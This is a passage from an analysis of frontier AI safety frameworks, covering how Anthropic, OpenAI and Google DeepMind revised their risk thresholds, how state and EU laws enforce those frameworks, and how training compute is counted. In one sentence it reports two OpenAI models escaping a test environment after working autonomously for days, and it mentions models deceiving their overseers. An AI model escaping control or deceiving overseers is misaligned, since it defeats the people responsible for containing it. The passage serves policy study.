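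| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Thresholds for persuasion and autonomy | Other policies cover persuasion, and autonomy is a research topic | New criteria for which risks to track | Looser |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | No allowance for rivals' releases | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risk landscape may shift | Looser |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Mass misuse is likelier to come from jailbreaks than from theft | Looser |
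| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | No threshold for manipulation | A new threshold for harmful manipulation | Research on how AI can manipulate people | Stricter |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No training or release unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Company plans, kept apart from recommendations for the industry | One developer cannot control the total risk | Looser |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | A threshold at automating an entry-level researcher's work | A threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Earlier thresholds had proved ambiguous | Looser |
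| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons covered, sabotage not | Sabotage covered, radiological and nuclear weapons not | None for the removals | Mixed |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | Delays promised only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic may also pause in other situations | Clarification | Different |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not demand an outside review | The trust can request one and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Stricter |
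| Apr 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Thresholds only for severe harm | Additional, lower thresholds | To track harm that is significant but not severe | Stricter |
| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | An earlier definition of help with novel weapons | The current definition, based on replacing scarce specialists | To match the threat model better | Different |
| Jul 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Unclear whether AI that merely kept progress steady could meet the automated-research threshold | It cannot | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement | Looser |
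| Jul 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | All staff with regular clearance could read unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees can | Some information is too sensitive | Looser |

### Anthropic's early versions

Anthropic's 2023 policy set unusually specific rules for testing. It required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and a sixfold buffer between the company's models and a threshold. If a model was assessed as safe at 100 units of effective compute, the next assessment was due by 400 units, and the model was not supposed to reach the threshold before 600.

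In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It now had to make only informal estimates of how much more capable its models would soon become. Anthropic was right to admit that the factor of six had been a guess, but dropping it left outsiders without a figure to hold the company to.

The same revision made Anthropic responsible for showing that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Few frameworks have had such a clear rule for inconclusive results, and Anthropic followed it when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Version 3.4 has no such general rule. The automated-research threshold is now met if Anthropic determines that it is, which leaves open what happens when the company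 can't tell.

Anthropic made two of the 2025 changes shortly before it released Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model. In one of them, in March, less than two months before the release, it withdrew its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic still had to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but it no longer had to decide in advance how.

The other change narrowed Anthropic's security duties on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security protects a model's weights against thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from this standard, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threat from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to such use, and that few employees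 could steal the weights.

A thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, so a single theft could cause the mass misuse that worried Anthropic. The argument works only if insider theft is much less likely than a serious jailbreak, but Anthropic gave no estimate of either in the changelog.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that this implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the language in February 2026 and introduced the current split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the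 whole industry.

For example, version 2.2 required at least protection against theft by state-level attackers for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 moved that standard to the industry recommendations. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets against which it grades itself but which it does not treat as hard commitments.

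Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected thresholds to create agreement about danger, but models approached them without clearly passing them, and these uncertain results were weak grounds for governments or rivals to act. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, could not yet be met and would probably require help from national security agencies.

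Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic adds that the careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on how much a pause would change other companies' behaviour. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 1 point each, for a total of about 2.5. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 2. It would rise above 2.5 only if the pause raised each careless developer's contribution by more than 0.25 points. That could happen if the careful company's research had been keeping the others safer, or if by pausing it lost a chance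 to win stronger laws. But a pause could also embarrass competitors or persuade a government to act, which would lower the total further. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of these effects, and the company acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's arguments, which concerns incentives. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. A company that can continue has less to lose by being honest, but its honesty may then change very little. Williams and Freund think a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk but defends a release would attract much less attention than a pause.

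Some sympathetic observers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and they doubted that it would ever have paused. They preferred an open change of policy to a promise that the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it supports the critics' main point, because a limit that even sympathetic observers never expected to hold could not have worked as a criterion.

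### Rivals and marginal risk

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception based on what other developers did. Under the first policy, the company might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 made the exception much easier to invoke, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

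Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them because of a rival. As Williams and Freund note, it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or if other companies do the same. The two versions differ most when evidence about rivals is poor, because Anthropic's promises to delay require clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its rivals' safety. It has not promised to delay if the race is close and even one rival is careless.

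Anthropic must now also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. This could spread good practice, though Anthropic need not delay a release while it catches up.

The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let each company lower its standard in response to a rival's conduct. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. Because of this requirement and the duty to stay more protective than the rival, the clause does not let OpenAI simply copy the least careful company, but OpenAI decides whether it has met both conditions.

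All these clauses rely on marginal risk, which can be small for each model even when the total risk is large. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger. Together, the companies could then justify a total risk that none of them would have accepted from a single model.

Anthropic tries to limit this problem by also discussing absolute risk. It must state in its risk reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. If it relies partly on marginal risk while the industry-wide danger is high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Readers could at least see how much the company's case depended on its rivals. Neither Anthropic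 nor OpenAI has set a total level of risk above which the marginal-risk argument no longer applies.

### Automated research, a moving definition

Anthropic has changed its automated-research threshold more often than any other. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 for systems that could significantly advance AI development, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could automate an entry-level researcher's job. It would then have required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

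Version 3.0 kept only the upper threshold, which is compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis. That same month, Opus 4.6 scored so high that most of the automated tests could not rule out that it had reached the entry-level threshold.

Anthropic then revised the definition in April and July. Version 3.0 used the rate of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 as its comparison. Because that period had ended, an outsider could estimate the rate once and use it for every later model. The current comparison also requires an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help, which is closer to what worries Anthropic but harder to check.

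### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's first framework, issued on 18 December 2023, graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training.

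In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, explaining that each now carried specific duties. The lower levels had carried few, since OpenAI could release a medium-risk model anyway, but they had given outsiders a rough idea of how close a model was to being dangerous.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. Either framework could have allowed the release of a model with high-risk abilities. The bigger loss was a defined limit on remaining risk, which the old framework set at "medium". OpenAI's definition of that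 level was vague, but the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", doesn't specify a level at all.

OpenAI also changed which dangers the framework covers. It introduced its current conditions for setting a threshold and reclassified nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks as subjects for research. It moved persuasion to its other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework now applied only to dangers that OpenAI could name and measure.

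Later events support part of this objection. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment after reportedly working on their own for days. OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy at the time because it had decided that it didn't yet understand this danger well enough to set one. That decision was scientifically defensible, since a threshold without a good test leads to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. But if a company removes a threshold because it can't measure the danger, it will have fewer rules for the dangers it understands least.

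The 2025 text was stricter in some respects. OpenAI began to require a report on how well its safeguards worked as well as one on what the model could do. It also required safeguards during the development of Critical models, though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not specified those safeguards.

### Has OpenAI's new framework appeared?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite of its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August, it wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, although OpenAI had revised it in 2025.

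On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing definition. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) and a review before a model moves to the next stage. These additions are substantial, and a revised framework could incorporate them, but the published thresholds are still the ones that OpenAI considers inadequate for its newest models.

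### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework since the first version in May 2024. In February 2025, it recommended a level of security for each Critical Capability Level and began to address models that might deceive their overseers. In September 2025, it added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two developers reached opposite conclusions about whether a similar danger needed a threshold.

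The Tracked Capability Levels of April 2026 make Google DeepMind's framework stricter on paper and could provide earlier warnings. But the company still decides what must be done when a model reaches one of its levels, so the longer list of thresholds has not reduced its discretion much.

### Learning or convenience?

If a developer can rewrite a limit when it wants to exceed it, the limit does not constrain the developer, and a reviewer who objects to a release may find that the rule has changed. An aircraft manufacturer with a non-compliant design cannot rewrite the rule, because the FAA controls it.

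The developers reply that their early thresholds were guesses about technology that did not yet exist. They published the 2023 versions when language models were essentially chat programs. OpenAI wrote its framework as a guide to recognising progress and planning a response, well before its models approached the abilities it describes. OpenAI has also misjudged its models more recently. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. Keeping a rule based on a bad forecast could be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

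If the critics are right, developers can be expected to loosen their rules shortly before the rules begin to constrain them. Several changes fit this prediction. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements eight days before it released Opus 4, and it replaced its entry-level research threshold in the same month that its tests could no longer rule out a model having reached it. OpenAI revised its framework just before it released its o3 reasoning model, and about three months before it first treated a model as High for biological risk.

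The dates alone can't separate the two explanations, because a company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic could hardly have discovered that its research tests were too easy before a model passed them. The stated reasons help. Anthropic made its assessments less frequent because it had found that teams were rushing to finish tests instead of improving them. But it cited no new evidence for excluding insiders, and could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard.

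Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment falls somewhere between. Slow government action and years of ambiguous test results were new information, but the problem of reckless competitors wasn't new, since Anthropic had provided for it in 2023. The company acted before a pause became necessary, which avoided changing the rule during a crisis but also meant that no one could see whether the commitment would work.

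Other cases count against the critics. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 when it could have raised the threshold instead. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework, but in September it still applied the old Critical definition to Astra, after expensive delays. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds when they could affect its next models. Published rules evidently constrain the companies that write them to some extent. They have done so least where compliance would have required a long pause or security that the company did not know how to build, which is where the public would most need a firm limit.

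### Keeping a changing threshold checkable

Freezing the thresholds would not solve this problem. A reviewer could work with a changing threshold if the developer had to follow rules when changing it. At present, Anthropic must publish a new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so it can announce a weaker rule and start using it on the same day.

The most useful addition would be for developers to assess every model already in training or testing under both the old and new text whenever they change a threshold, and to publish both results. If a model passed only under the new text, the developer would have to defend the change as part of its decision to release the model. Developers could still correct mistakes, but they could not use a revision to hide an awkward result.

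A notice period would help when developers loosen their rules. A developer could adopt stricter rules at once but wait, say, 90 days before relying on a looser one. A long delay for every amendment would be impractical, since Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy in about 14 weeks, and nobody benefits from delaying a stricter rule. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 under the older, broader security standard or wait until August 2025.

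Someone other than the developer should decide which changes count as looser. Many revisions are looser in some ways and stricter in others, as when Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was safe. An outside body could classify each change, with the power to refuse a looser rule or to waive the notice period if the old rule was itself causing danger. The Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves Anthropic's outside reviewers, so giving it a similar power over thresholds would be a modest extension. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and a body that worked with several developers could more easily notice when they were all loosening the same rule.

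When developers publish their reasons for a change, they should also say what they have learned since the previous version. Anthropic's changelog often does this well, and its explanation of why three-month assessments failed is specific enough to dispute. But the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without explanation. If reviewers know why a threshold was removed, they can ask for it to be restored when the facts change.

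## Does the law hold developers to their thresholds?

A voluntary threshold becomes legally binding when lawmakers require a developer to publish a safety framework and penalise it for departing from that framework. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws. Developers still choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them, but they can't ignore them. The European Union also expects developers to justify their thresholds.

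### California's law

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, and it is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

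The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no capability threshold of its own and no minimum level of protection.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

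- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but is narrower on hacking. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it attacked a city's hospitals, the cyber part of the definition would not cover the attack, though the model might well have reached OpenAI's High threshold.

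The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if only a rival's chatbot provides them. California's law is stricter here than the developers' own frameworks, which let them take account of what rivals have released.

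A developer has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to let a company loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

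A company that fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report a serious incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue.

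Earlier drafts were tougher. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to another from the California Legislature. Without audits, the attorney general has no routine way to discover that a company has broken its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, because employees who work on the risk of serious incidents are the most likely to know of a violation, and the law protects them if they report it.

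### New York, Illinois and the federal challenge

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. The main difference for thresholds is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the original limits of $10 million and $30 million reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

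New York has also created an office that can make rules, which could in principle clarify how much detail is enough. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Kathy Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would go beyond holding companies to their own promises. In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

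Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require audits. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit requirements do not begin until January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states.

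The federal government could still disrupt these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York and Illinois completed their laws despite the order. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute could remove California's duties without replacing them.

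### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products and services that use the model. Unlike California's, its definition has no figure for deaths or damage. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining providers for breaking them.

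The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, comes closer than any of the state laws to requiring a risk criterion.

Signatories must define risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the current model's level. Signatories must also set acceptance criteria, explaining how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method works.

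The developer must then apply a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and the possible failure of safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at 50 percent success on a test, a developer that expects users to gain ten points with better prompts might treat a score of 40 percent as reaching it. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

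A signatory to the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. It must also arrange tests by qualified evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of it, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. A developer may also go ahead without outside tests if it looked early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

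CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk they consider acceptable, but argues that having to define this beforehand prevents them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. The protection is weaker than that, because although a developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before a release, the Code sets no waiting period for later updates. The developer only has to explain the changes in a changelog and give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, access to the new text within five business days.

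### Following a text and having an adequate one

A regulator could check whether a company followed its own framework, or whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a reckless company promises to add safeguards once half of all novices can complete a practice task related to weapons with a model's help. It then releases a model with which 45 percent succeed, without safeguards. A careful company promises safeguards at 5 percent, then releases a model at 6 percent without them. California's attorney general could sue the careful company for breaking its promise but would have no obvious case against the reckless one, whose model is far more dangerous.

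| Law | Status in December 2026 | Did the company follow its text? | Was the text adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | The attorney general can sue | The attorney general can challenge missing subjects or misleading statements, but not a threshold set too high |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The attorney general can sue | As in California, but the text must also be detailed |
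| Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | An outside auditor checks every year, and the attorney general can sue | The required audit is of compliance |
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Duties apply | The AI Office can request evidence | The framework must be state of the art, and the company must justify its acceptance criteria |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines requirements from the Code and SB 53 into a framework for an imaginary developer. METR did not believe that the framework was state of the art or that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires both and SB 53 requires neither, so a company that adopted the framework might satisfy SB 53 but would have trouble defending it under the Code.

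A regulator can use its power to challenge a weak framework only if it has the expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and raising pay to compete for technical staff. A well-staffed office could reject a poor argument, but it would still have no agreed level of acceptable risk for judging a competent one.

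### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI responded by publishing a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller document under the European Code. The *Preparedness Framework* remains a separate policy and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

This separation may limit what California can enforce. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level. In the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises only not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The newer framework also has no equivalent of the passage disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the duty to comply covers only the framework OpenAI has designated, the company could break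 its promise to halt without violating that duty.

The attorney general could reply in two ways. First, OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which suggests that a court should read them together. Second, the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, though OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it made the promise reasonably and in good faith.

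The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains few commitments that an outsider could catch OpenAI breaking. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it "may" consult external experts. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time. It sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a new tier, but the framework does not list them.

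The document also gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends heavily on how people use a model. The AI Office can check whether the fuller version contains suitable tiers, but the public cannot.

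Anthropic also handles legal definitions in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This separation lets a company try ambitious commitments in its own policy without risking a lawsuit each time one proves impractical, and use the law's definitions without adopting them as its view of what matters. However, it also means that regulators may be unable to enforce the policy outsiders know best.

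### Does enforcement reward vague wording?

The attorney general can check whether a company has kept to a numerical threshold, but a company whose framework uses a word such as "significant" can defend itself by disputing what the word means. Making frameworks binding can therefore punish the developers who write the clearest ones, which gives companies good reason to keep theirs vague.

The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would find it safest not to talk about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and a large developer can't stay completely silent, because it must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. But it could still stop volunteering doubts like those OpenAI announced about Astra in August.

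However, the law cannot be the main cause of the vagueness. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, and words such as "significantly" were already common when frameworks were still voluntary. Legal liability gives developers another reason to leave their definitions open, but nobody has shown how much difference it makes.

Supporters of these laws think binding text makes developers easier to challenge. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Before SB 53, an outsider who found a broken promise could do little more than publicise it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that even an ambiguous text can help, because critics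 could point to a particular sentence and a law that made it binding, and OpenAI had to defend its reading.

The foothold is useful, but it will shrink if companies replace sentences like that one with references to holistic judgement. Lawmakers can counter this by making vagueness a violation too. New York requires detail and the Code requires measurable tiers, so under either one a regulator can object to a threshold that nobody could test. Thresholds can be written precisely, as in one of METR's example tiers, which starts when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Illinois's auditors may add some pressure, since an auditor who cannot tell whether a company complied with a clause has a reason to say so in the audit.

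Raising penalties makes sense only if the law also requires developers to make detailed promises. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that stands to earn much more from an early release. A far larger fine would deter more violations, but it would also make precise promises riskier for developers.

### The laws and the five tests

None of these laws reliably fixes thresholds in advance, because a company can still change a threshold after seeing a model's results. The laws do make it more visible when a company rewrites its framework, and under the European Code a regulator gets the new text quickly.

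The laws expand governments' access to evidence more than the public's. Every three months by default, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but these are exempt from public-records requests. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the originals for five years. The AI Office has far better access, since it receives an almost entirely unredacted report on each model, with the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An outside expert challenging a decision about the model would usually have only a summary.

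Reviewers will probably agree more often on whether a company missed a deadline or left out a required subject than on whether it crossed its own threshold. Under the state laws, any ambiguity in the developer's wording carries over into the legal requirement. A court could eventually settle what a disputed sentence means, but only for that company's text, which the company could then replace. The Code's measurable tiers should help reviewers agree on which tier a model has reached, but not on whether the risk at that tier is acceptable.

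California and New York use specific figures to tie their rules to harm, but those figures cover only the size of a disaster, not its probability. Two reviewers could agree that a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 60 people and still disagree about whether that risk is "material". The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the result as a word such as "moderate".

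The consequences of a violation are clearer than those of crossing a threshold. California can fine a company for departing from its framework, but SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a model before release, a power the FAA has over aircraft designs. The Code requires signatories to hold back a model with unacceptable risks, but the developer decides whether the risks are unacceptable. The AI Office may not receive the report justifying that decision until the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report first.

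## Can training compute or prediction loss serve as a criterion?

European and American lawmakers used the amount of computation that goes into training a model to decide which models their laws cover. Computation is a quantity, unlike "significant help" with a weapon, so two competent people with the same records should get nearly the same total. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers also limit themselves by prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Neither measure depends on the vague words that make capability thresholds hard to apply, but it is less clear how well either one indicates danger.

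### The compute thresholds in force

| Where | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²³ FLOP | Commission guidelines generally treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as "general-purpose", which brings basic documentation duties |
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks |
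| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model is a "frontier model", and the laws on safety frameworks apply to its developer |

California's compute threshold is ten times as high as the European threshold for systemic risk.

The European figure of 10²⁵ only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below that figure does, based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users. California's statute has no such exceptions. State officials can recommend a different figure, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

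The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought the same amount of computation could be much more dangerous in one field than in another, a distinction the current thresholds do not make.

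### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

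A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore falls just below the European line for systemic risk, and the same model with 17 trillion tokens falls just above it:

- 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The extra 13 percent of data changes the model's legal status but would probably make little difference to what it can do.

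The formula is an approximation, and applying it requires conventions, such as which parameters to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, the correct N is 100 billion, and using the full trillion would overstate the computation tenfold.

An inspector could check the estimate against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35 percent, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁴. Two honest estimates can thus fall on opposite sides of a 10²⁵ threshold, but an inspector could use the chips' logs to resolve the difference.

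### What to include in the count

The formula works best for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers now do much more than that. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the successful ones. Writing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N. If the model that trained on 15 trillion tokens then wrote 4 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from half of them, it would use another 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

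- writing: 2 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 0.8 × 10²⁴
- learning: 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴

The total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model exceeds the European threshold only if the count includes reinforcement learning.

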